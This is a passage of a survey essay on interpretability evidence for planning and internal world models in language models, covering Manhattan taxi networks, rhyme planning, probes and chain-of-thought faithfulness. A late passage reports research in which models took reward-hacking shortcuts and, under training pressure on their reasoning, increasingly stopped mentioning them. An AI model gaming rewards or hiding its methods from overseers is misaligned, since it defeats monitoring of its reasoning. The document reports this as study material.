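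In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues placed arbitrary words on a five-by-five grid and prompted the model with a long list of them, in the order a random walk across the grid visited them. The model's activations came to form a surface that resembled the grid. Moving the activations along one direction of this surface changed the predicted horizontal position on the grid but barely changed the vertical position. Because the arrangement was arbitrary, the model must have learned it from the prompt rather than in training.

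Steering works in much the same way for the week and the grid, although only the week is decoupled from the input. Successful steering is evidence that a structure guides action, but researchers have to establish separately where the structure comes from. Structures built from the prompt may also be less dependable. According to Beckmann and colleagues, Michael Lepori and colleagues (2026) found that models can form such structures but fail to use them when a task requires them.

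### Detours in Manhattan

Work on the taxi networks includes both the best-known evidence against internal maps and the most complete attempt to explain that evidence. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of ride through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections: shortest routes, shortest routes with some random variation, and random walks. The prompt did not include the current intersection or the street layout. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

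More demanding tests gave a different picture. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, with random walks the best. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of the networks' turns with randomly chosen legal ones. The table gives the proportion of rides that remained valid:

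| Training rides | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes with variation | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The networks trained on shortest routes failed after very few detours. The random-walk network handled them much better, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its rides still contained impossible streets. To check whether occasional random errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to rides from the true map. The map reconstructed from those rides was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors weren't just random.

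Beckmann and colleagues explain why the random-walk network loses track of the taxi's position. Its patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of the available space, so they overlap. Training included almost no long rides that were still far from their destination. On such rides, the signal for the true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can outweigh it. The network then outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection, which is why its errors don't look like random slips.

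The researchers tested this explanation by adding the correct intersection's pattern to the activations after every move. The proportion of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score for matching continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Weakening the correct signal and adding noise produced illegal turns in rides that had been going well. Performance therefore depended on how closely the internal position matched the real one, the kind of dependence that success relevance requires.

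These edits moved the marker on the map without changing the map itself. To test the streets, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's pattern increased most. For 76.6% of the streets it was the pattern for the correct next intersection, and for 93.3% that pattern was among the top five. The network's processing therefore tends to follow the links between intersections, as causal sensitivity requires. A separate structure represents the direction of the destination. Fixing it to point a certain way made the taxi head that way, while removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach.

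The network may exploit a resemblance based on legal turns rather than the more map-like one based on location. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, more so than intersections that are close together. This helps the network avoid illegal turns, because confusing two intersections does no immediate harm if they allow the same turns. The less similar the two patterns are, the more likely an illegal turn becomes. Success therefore depends partly on whether intersections with similar patterns also have similar turning options, whereas the readable latitude and longitude have no demonstrated role.

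The defence of the random-walk network doesn't extend to the other two. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 17.1% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes with variation, and 12.7% in the one trained on shortest routes without it. They also found much weaker traces of the streets in both. Vafa and colleagues' verdict that the map is incoherent still seems plausible for these two networks. All three networks predict legal turns on ordinary rides, so we can't tell from that success alone which of them has a good map.

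The taxi networks also can't settle whether a text predictor represents the world or only the text. Every training ride obeyed the street map, so a turn that never occurs at an intersection in the text is almost always one the streets don't allow. Williams's experiment needs cases like Sydney and Canberra, where the text and the world differ. Researchers could create such cases by training a network on rides whose drivers regularly report turns they couldn't have made.

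## Experiments on planning that is not written down

In most of the interventions described so far, a network used an internal structure to choose the next thing it wrote, such as the taxi's next turn. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to look slightly further ahead to break its lines, because it compared the space left with the length of a word it hadn't yet written. A model might also choose a word much earlier and then pick the words in between to lead up to it. Its activations would then contain a representation of a word that isn't yet in the text, and that representation would guide the output. Researchers call this *latent planning* when the model doesn't write the plan down.

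### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for latent planning in how Haiku writes rhymes. They asked it to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the end. The researchers expected it to improvise, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work.

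To see inside the model, they trained a second network to reproduce the output of its MLPs with 30 million units called *features*. Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to a single recognisable thing, such as a particular word, so they are easier to interpret than raw activations. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and neither is in the prompt.

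When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit changed the last word and also removed the comparison "like a starving", since the line no longer ended in "rabbit". The researchers traced what had made the model write "like" in the original line and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted other features that respond to comparisons.

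They also added a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, and the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. One line they list as a success ends with "a timid hare" instead, which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents something about the animal as well as the word. In the carrot couplet, the same edit had an effect only at the line break.

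This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes plans, but it comes from a small number of examples. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or their method missed the plan.

### Forward and backward planning

The rabbit had two effects on the couplet, since it fixed how the line ended and it shaped the words before the end. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both. Suppose a model has received n tokens and has an internal representation of some word or concept t. On their definition, the model engages in latent planning if that representation does two things:

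- *Forward planning*: it causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k > 1.
- *Backward planning*: it causes the model to output earlier words that prepare a place for t.

After the words "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin. If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the model was planning forward. But it could predict the next word, "is", without representing the capital, so Austin probably didn't help to produce that word, and there would be no backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen also explain why it isn't enough for a probe to predict later words. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict what it will write several steps ahead, although counting in twos requires no plan.

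Their main experiment uses beginnings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model must anticipate the word "accountant". They tested five models from Qwen-3, a family of open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but "a" is the more common article, and the two smallest models wrote it every time. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The smaller models sometimes got the grammar wrong even when they could work out the answer. In a similar task about how many dogs remain after some have left, they wrote "there are 1 dog".

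Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that were active at the word "is" and represented a word still to come. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing the features made the models worse at producing "an", and multiplying them made the models much better at it. Neither edit made much difference where "a" was correct, probably because the models write "a" by default and need the planned word only to switch to "an". Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't improve performance.

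The planning features work largely through other features, some of which specifically promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested a less interesting explanation of these results, that the "accountant" feature just happens to raise the probability of "an" directly. They changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, so that only the direct influence on the output remained. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and multiplying them made the models worse as often as it made them better. Another possible explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word and chooses "an" as the start of it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1" in the sentence about dogs, where the models also plan.

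The vehicle and consumer in Gładziejewski's account of action guidance are unusually easy to identify in this experiment. The vehicle is the set of "accountant" features, and the consumer is the set of features that promote "an". The consumer succeeds only if the word after "an" begins with a vowel sound.

The same models planned much less when they completed couplets. The largest produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to an approaching line ending became active, and attention then brought in the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for that sound and strengthened those for another. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning.

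The words before the rhyme also changed, but they didn't suit the new rhyme any better. When the researchers removed the last word and had the steered model supply it again, the model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the changed ones. In a minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active slightly before that word. Adding such features while a model continued a simple story sometimes led it to write a whole phrase that fit the word, such as "in the night".

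Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary training does little to encourage backward planning, because the training text supplies "an" even when the model predicts "a". Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Rhymes in 23 other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more backward planning than this in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including models from the Qwen-3 family. They collected first lines for ten rhyme sounds and averaged the activations at the end of the lines with each sound. To push a model from one sound to another, they added

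1.5 × (average for the new sound − average for the old sound)

to its activations at a single position. After a line ending in "wing", a model called Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme, as "golden" prepares for "light" even for a reader who hasn't seen the first line. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. In every model, the new word had the intended rhyme sound more often than chance would predict. This happened about as often for lines written under steering as for ordinary lines, so the steering had changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

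The studies may disagree about Qwen-3 because they made different edits. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the rhyme features that an automatic rule could find, and they acknowledge that the rule misses many. The other edit used the difference between two averages, which includes everything that distinguishes the two sounds, so it may have captured more of whatever guides the line.

However, not all of these results clearly show planning. In most of the models, steering had a large effect only at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations at "wing" is much like changing the input word, and any model that can rhyme will produce a different line if that word changes. The results show that the rhyme shapes the words leading up to it, but the model could be attending to "wing" each time it generates a word.

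### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models look back in this way. They studied couplets in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In ordinary text, a probe for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, a probe at the line break could often predict the rhyming word, which also came about eight tokens later. In the larger models, probes predicted the rhyme clearly better from the line break than from the first word after it.

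Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test which position the models rely on. One of their prompts has the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and a matching prompt ends with "fear" instead. They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". A successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear", although the prompt still said "fright". The table shows the results when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position:

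| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. The other 13 models, including large ones where a probe could read the rhyme from the line-break activations, relied on the original rhyme word throughout.

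Replacing activations one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. Up to about layer 30, changing the activations at the last word was very effective. After that it had little effect, while changing those at the line break became effective. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the second lines had the new rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs.

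They traced this handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, chosen because they attend most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word. Replacing the output of the top three had almost no effect, but replacing all five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. In a stricter test, they changed only the information that these heads carry from the rhyme word to the line break. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about nine tenths of the peak rate. Random sets of heads had no effect.

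The handoff matters for whether a structure is decoupled from the input. If a model keeps attending to "fright", it is still getting the rhyme from its prompt, like the shop blind that depends on its light sensor. In Gemma-3-27B, the activations at the line break can guide the second line even when they conflict with a word that is still in the prompt. This test resembles the one suggested earlier for "class", in which researchers would block access to a word and test whether a later position still needed it.

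The line break gets its information from the rhyme word a few layers earlier. The model can use this copy without the original, but the copy adds no new information. Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" do add information, because the prompt contains neither word and the knowledge that they rhyme with "grab it" must come from the model's weights. Ma and Rui caution that the activations they inserted at the line break might have an influence that the model's natural activations there do not.

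In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as part of a plan if it promotes a later token and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. If the later token already appears in the prompt, they record the case as "can't say", because the model may only be attending to the prompt.

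By these criteria, the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised on the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. But the same model planned in some programming tasks. When it had to sort pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma partly because of a feature for the "1" that would appear later in the sorting rule. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

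Some of the cases are less convincing than others. In another task, the supposed plan for a "2" in a formula starts in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. The network has done very little computation by then, so the feature probably doesn't stand for part of the formula yet.

### How far ahead models look

The form of a couplet indicates roughly where the next rhyme must fall. Most text has no such cue, and models' information about later words usually fades quickly with distance. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) studied two models as they generated random samples. The models' activations contained some information about later items, but much less with each step further ahead.

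How fast the information fades depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small networks on several kinds of data and compressed their activations into short codes. They then measured how much the code A for a network's processing of the prompt reveals about the code B for its state at a later token, using mutual information:

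I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

This measure is zero if knowing A gives no information about B. For sentences from an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. The pattern was different when the network had to find a path between two points from a list of links. On short paths with two intermediate points, the network's processing of the prompt gave more information about the second of these than about the first, as it would if the network worked backwards from the goal.

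Each of these puzzles had two correct paths and one decoy. When the network wrote one correct path, its activations contained information about the other. In networks with ordinary next-token training, the activations held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on longer ones. A planner that compares routes before choosing would show this pattern. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so they don't know whether the information about the unused path influenced the choice.

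Other researchers have looked for plans on the scale of paragraphs and stories. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from a small Llama model's activations at a paragraph break. Their best method recovered about as much as the model could predict from the paragraph's first five tokens. They count this as limited planning because they define planning as the presence of decodable information about later text. It wouldn't qualify under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, since nothing shows that the information guides what the model writes.

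In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and divided them into 23,355 events, each of which changed a character, a relationship or the outside world. Probes on a model's activations at the end of one event could predict something about the types of at least the next four. But the text alone also gives clues about later events. For example, a reader who has just seen two characters quarrel may expect their relationship to change. Jung and colleagues also gave the task to probes that saw only a numerical summary of the text so far. The activation probes were reliably better than these at predicting the type of the next event, but not the types of later ones.

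Jung and colleagues also steered one of the models, OLMo, throughout each story along the direction that predicted social events. At a fairly high strength, this raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24 points. The same method failed with a Gemma model, even though social events were about as easy to predict from its activations. Steering a whole story can't show that the model normally uses a plan at the end of an event, and they don't claim that it does.

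### When the future is a by-product

Information about later words could be in the activations even if a model never prepares for them. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways it could get there. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it. On the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. For example, features related to food and animals may help the model predict the word right after "carrot", and they would also help someone guess that the next line will end with "rabbit".

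To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained models without the incentive to compute things only for later positions. If pre-caching mattered, these models should do noticeably worse. The effect was small for models the size of GPT-2, which favours breadcrumbs, but pre-caching became more important in larger models.

More recent evidence also favours breadcrumbs for general text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports an experiment on Gemma 2 in which a simple linear map learned to predict words up to five tokens further ahead. The map relied less on features that the model had learned for the sake of later tokens than on features that help directly with the next token. If pre-caching explained the model's look-ahead, the map should have relied most on the first kind.

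The breadcrumbs hypothesis is a serious objection to treating probe results as evidence of planning, but it is a weaker objection to the intervention results. The "accountant" features help the model choose "an" as the next token, so they may well be breadcrumbs in Wu and colleagues' sense. But they help with that choice only because they indicate which word is coming, which is what backward planning requires. Action guidance depends on what the features do, not on whether the model computed them for the next token or for later ones.

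### Holding a word in mind

A model can also carry a representation that has no role in what it is writing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to "think about" a word while writing an unrelated sentence that they had been given. The models represented the word more strongly than when they were told not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. In some models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the output.

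The model keeps a representation of a word active while producing unrelated text, which looks like the purest case of offline use. But the prompt names the word, and Lindsey suggests that attention may carry it forward from there, more strongly when the instruction marks it as important. Blocking attention to that part of the prompt would show whether the representation can persist without it. Even if it can, the representation seems to guide nothing in Opus 4 and 4.1, whereas Gładziejewski's third condition requires that a vehicle be able to guide action without its object.

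### Why a planned word is not yet a map

A planned word is more like an item on a shopping list than like a map, which represents how things are. If a shopper comes home without the milk on the list, the mistake is in the shopping, not the list. Similarly, if Haiku planned "rabbit" and then wrote "habit", it would have departed from its plan, but the plan wouldn't have been false. Gładziejewski's conditions are about vehicles that can misrepresent their objects. In Grush's terms, the planned word resembles a command to the muscles more than a prediction of where the arm will end up.

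The difference is smaller if action means active inference, because an organism then acts to make its predictions come true, and one state can serve as both prediction and goal. However, the couplet experiments don't test whether the model writes to bring about an input it predicts.

Some planned words are also descriptions. In the sentence about dogs, "1" is both the word the model is about to write and the number of dogs left. A model that represented 2 instead would have the number of dogs wrong, and so would choose the wrong verb. Games might provide richer examples. Ma and Rui mention a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and colleagues, which found evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. To look ahead in chess, a network must allow for the opponent's replies, which it doesn't choose, so it would need to represent how the game is likely to go as well as its own planned moves.

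Structural resemblance is harder to find in these experiments. A feature for "rabbit" can be strong, weak or absent, but on its own it has no parts whose relations could mirror those among the parts of something else. Representations of rhyme sounds have slightly more structure. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 represents the ending of a word like "stayed" with some features for the vowel and others for the final consonant, which matches how the sound is made up. But they edited these features together, so their experiment doesn't show whether the relation between the vowel and consonant features matters.

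The "accountant" feature is presumably also part of a larger network of associations with records, money and offices, and those associations might resemble real relations among jobs. But an experiment that strengthens or removes one word does not change the relations between words. The path-finding networks may represent whole routes, which are relational, but the prompt supplies the layout and the evidence includes no interventions.

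These plans also reach only a short way ahead. In the article task, the model looks one word past the word it is choosing, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning several tokens ahead was rare even in their largest model. Gładziejewski sets no minimum distance, so a plan for the word after next could in principle meet his conditions. But short plans are harder to tell apart from ready-made phrases, and they give a model little opportunity to compare alternatives before committing to one. Larger models may well plan further ahead. Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024, could already prepare for a word seven words away, and planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family.

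## Whether written reasoning is offline use of an internal model

Most of the unwritten plans that researchers have found reach only a few words ahead. A model that writes a chain of thought can go much further, because it can work on a problem for thousands of words before it answers. Unless it uses tools, it receives no outside input while it does this, like the reader in a European flat with a map of Tokyo. But that reader has the map in front of her, whereas the model has only its prompt and what it has written so far, and it isn't obvious that it also uses a map inside the network.

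### Running without correction

When Grush's emulator runs offline, without correction from the senses, each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. A reasoning model also starts each step from its own last output, because every token it writes joins its input:

emulator offline: new estimate = V × last estimate + command

reasoning model: new text = last text + a token sampled from P(token | last text)

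Neither formula includes a measurement, so nothing from outside can correct a mistake. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and never notices its errors, 67% of its 20-step chains will be correct throughout.

The emulator overwrites its estimate at each step, whereas the model's text accumulates, so the model can go back to the prompt or any earlier step. The emulator also receives its commands from elsewhere in the brain and predicts only their results, while a language model writes both the moves and their results. A model that writes "left, then right, then left" may just be rehearsing moves. If it writes "left takes me to the market", it is also predicting a result, and it can't reliably get such predictions right without information about where the turns lead.

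Suppose the prompt asks for a walking route from the station to the museum in a small town and mentions that Bridge Street is closed. It doesn't describe the streets, but the model learned their layout in training. The table shows where each part of the plan could come from:

| What the model writes | In the prompt | In the earlier steps | Supplied by activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Station Road leads to the market." | The starting point | Nothing | Where Station Road leads |
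| "Bridge Street goes from there to the museum, but it's closed." | The destination and the closure | The current position, the market | Where Bridge Street leads |
| "Mill Lane goes from the market to the park." | The closure | The current position and the rejected street | Where Mill Lane leads |
| "Park Road goes from the park to the museum, so that works." | The destination | The current position, the park | Where Park Road leads |

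In the satellite navigation analogy, the network contains the map and the text contains the marker. If the prompt had described every street, the text would also contain the map.

### Trying things out before acting

The model rejects Bridge Street while planning a walk that nobody has taken. Gładziejewski's large car similarly tests miniature grooves before driving. The main reason to count written reasoning as decoupled use is that a model can use it to deal with absent, future and merely possible situations, and to compare several options before anything happens.

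There is good evidence that models take up options and later drop them. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In many chains on mathematics problems, the open model gpt-oss-20b confidently gave an answer at some cutoff that it abandoned later in the full chain. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). Most of the same interim answers came up again when the model attempted the same problem several times, so they weren't random slips.

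In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied passages where a model backtracks or suddenly realises something. These passages occurred almost only in responses where a probe on the activations also showed a large shift in the answer the model was heading for. The results were inconsistent on whether the passages and the shifts happen at the same moment.

A program outside the network can also organise the search. In the Tree of Thoughts method from 2023, the model proposes several partial solutions, evaluates them and continues from the promising ones. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, report that the method raised the success rate from 4% to 74% in a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24. But because the program keeps track of the options, the gain is weak evidence of what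 the network can do by itself.

Reasoning about what would have happened is a harder case, because the situation never existed. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks on a numerical version of this task. Each prompt contained examples of a rule, y = βx + u, where β is the same throughout and u differs from case to case. The network had to work out what y would have been in one of these cases if x had been different. Suppose β is 2 and the case has x = 3 and y = 7. Then u must be 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 11. A network with GPT-2's design came close to the best possible accuracy without writing any steps.

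Miller and colleagues also prove that there is a shortcut, although this looks like imagining an alternative. The answer equals y + β × (new x − old x), or 7 + 2 × 2, and a network can compute that without representing u. Correct answers to "what if" questions therefore don't establish that a system has simulated anything.

Psychologists call a related ability *learning by thinking*: gaining new insight without new observations. Han and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which students who more often explained worked examples to themselves later solved more problems. Thinking can plausibly teach someone something if they have an internal model whose consequences they haven't fully worked out. A reasoning model may likewise arrive at a route that was not in its training text.

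Han and colleagues also explain that this can go wrong because a language model judges its reasoning with the same network that produced it, while people constantly check their thinking against perception and other people. They cite 2024 research that found that models correcting themselves without outside feedback often fail to remove errors and sometimes add new ones. An emulator that runs too long without sensory input would have the same problem.

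### Thinking before the question arrives

Some systems reason about a document before anyone has asked about it and save their notes for later (some developers call this "sleep-time compute"), much as a person might study a map for a trip they may never take. The model can't be writing the notes to justify an answer it has already chosen, because there is no question yet. When a question comes, however, the model reads the notes as text.

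Even without writing notes, a language model processes a document before it reaches a question that follows. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the document's tokens can't depend on that question. Qin and colleagues used this to find out what models have computed before the question. They gave a model statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt about another family, held the altered activations fixed, and asked questions.

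Gemma-3-27B answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and also Carol's mother, although the researchers hadn't altered the second statement. The model must have already linked the two statements into one family, with a middle position that any name could fill. But models mostly didn't combine links, for example to work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother, until a question required it. Writing notes would let a model combine them in advance, so the notes would add to what the activations already contain.

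### Whether the text is the vehicle

The steps a model writes return to it as input. Once the model has written "market", it can read its imagined position from the text, just as it can read the closure from the prompt. Its use of that position is therefore not decoupled from the input, even though the model wrote that input itself. The text may even be the map, since a list of sentences like "Mill Lane joins the market and the park" can structurally resemble a town, as any written directions can.

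One response is to count the text as part of the system. The crew in Grush's example plots the ship's position on a chart, which is outside their heads but on board the ship. Gładziejewski's strong condition also concerns the whole system, and it does not rule out a system that includes its own notes. This response is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion less interesting, because nobody doubted that writing can represent a town, and the open question is whether a structure inside the network does.

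A better response is that the network has to continue the text. In the museum example, where Mill Lane leads isn't in the prompt or the notes, so the network has to supply it. The objection therefore holds for the marker, but it fails for the layout unless the network has merely memorised the sentence about Mill Lane.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) separated a written step from the activations at that step. They gave two small Qwen3 models a list of facts about made-up words and asked questions that required two to six successive lookups, with each intermediate result written out. For each step, they also ran a version with one fact changed and copied the activations at the written result from that run into the original run. The word in the text stayed the same, but the activations now corresponded to another word, which would lead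 to a different, known final answer.

In the larger model, Qwen3-4B, the activation edit at layer 8 changed the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases. Inserting the same activations at a random position did so in 11.3% of cases, and changing the written word did so in 88.2%. In the smaller model, the activation edit worked in 54.8% of cases overall, and its success rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six.

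The larger model's answers usually followed the activations even when these conflicted with the text. This may not be evidence for an internal vehicle, because editing the activations had no effect from about layer 20 of 36, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge that in early layers it comes close to swapping the word. If we changed what someone saw when she looked at her notes, she would go wrong whether or not she had a map in her head. All the facts were also in the prompt, so the task didn't require a layout stored in the weights.

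### Whether the steps produce the answer

Written reasoning can't be a simulation that guides the answer if the model settled on that answer before reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests for such *post-hoc* reasoning by replacing the chain of thought with "..." or by inserting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the reasoning. The models often reasoned post hoc on the tasks in that study.

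How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the question. Boppana and colleagues compared a probe that predicts the final answer from the activations with a second language model that predicts it from only the written reasoning so far. They measured the difference in how fast the two became more accurate. A difference near zero means that the written reasoning reveals the answer about as fast as it forms in the activations.

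| | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easier questions, the probe could often decode the answer almost from the start, while the written reasoning continued as if the answer were undecided. On the hard ones, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning moved toward the answer at about the same pace as its activations, and GPT-OSS's matched less closely. Probes can't show that the written steps caused the answer, but Boppana and colleagues found much the same pattern when they interrupted the models and made them answer.

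Scalena and colleagues studied only questions that the model could not answer correctly without reasoning. Even on these, the model usually settled on its final answer well before it stopped writing, often within a single sentence. Gemma 4 often settled after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. The reasoning after that point often included sentences that seemed to recheck the answer but had almost no effect on it.

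They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers in the part before the model settled on an answer, it kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers in the later part, it kept its answer in 95%. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the model could still read the unaltered earlier part when the later part was wrong. Still, the earlier steps mattered, since altering them often changed the answer.

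*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step in a chain of thought usually has little effect, even if the step is important. Chains of thought repeat themselves, and a model can recover the information it needs from other steps. Experiments that change only one step may therefore underestimate how much the model relies on the chain as a whole.

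Replacing the whole chain is a stronger test. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports this test on a model that chooses movements from images and instructions. With the images and instructions unchanged, the model's decisions followed the substituted reasoning, even when that reasoning was plausible but wrong. This suggests that the model wasn't only copying phrases such as "turn right".

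On this evidence, written reasoning often helps a model produce an answer it can't find in one pass, but much of the reasoning has no effect when one pass is enough. This makes it hard to count written reasoning as offline use of an internal model. Steps that have no effect don't guide the answer, and steps that do guide it seem to work because the model reads them back, as one would expect if the text were the vehicle. Resolving this problem requires looking at what happens between two written steps, when the network turns one position into the next.

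### Causes that the text leaves out

Reasoning can help cause an answer and still omit other causes of it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. Some of these hints changed gpt-oss-120b's answers 35% of the time. A second model used the reasoning to predict what the first would have answered without the hint. Training the first model to write reasoning that supports accurate predictions raised the second model's score by 35 points out of 100. On more general variations of the questions, the gain was only 2 points. So a model can learn to mention a planted hint without its reasoning becoming a much better guide to its behaviour in general.

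Training can also have the opposite effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small existing run in which training acted on the written reasoning itself. The run wasn't part of any production model. Words associated with *reward hacking* (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the text probably caused the decline.

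The unmentioned shortcuts can't have depended on a written statement of the plan. Something in the activations must have guided them, perhaps helped by other parts of the text. This counts against the idea that the text always guides the model, but it doesn't suggest that the activations involved were anything like a map.

### Reasoning in activations without text

Some models reason without sampling words. At the end of each step, they pass a list of numbers from the top of the network back to the bottom to start the next. Text can't be the vehicle in such a model, because the model produces none until the answer.

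In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), researchers deleted and edited these lists, also known as continuous thoughts. The answer changed less often when they kept more of the early lists, so the early lists mattered most. Small edits in a chosen direction could also flip the answer. The lists therefore guide the output without being written down.

But an edit that pushes the output towards some answer might only strengthen a draft of that answer, without changing a relation between parts of a map. The researchers also trained a separate network to match the lists with the steps of ordinary written reasoning. Success at this shows that both contain similar information, which would be true of a list of moves as well as of a layout.

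### Catching a model consulting its map

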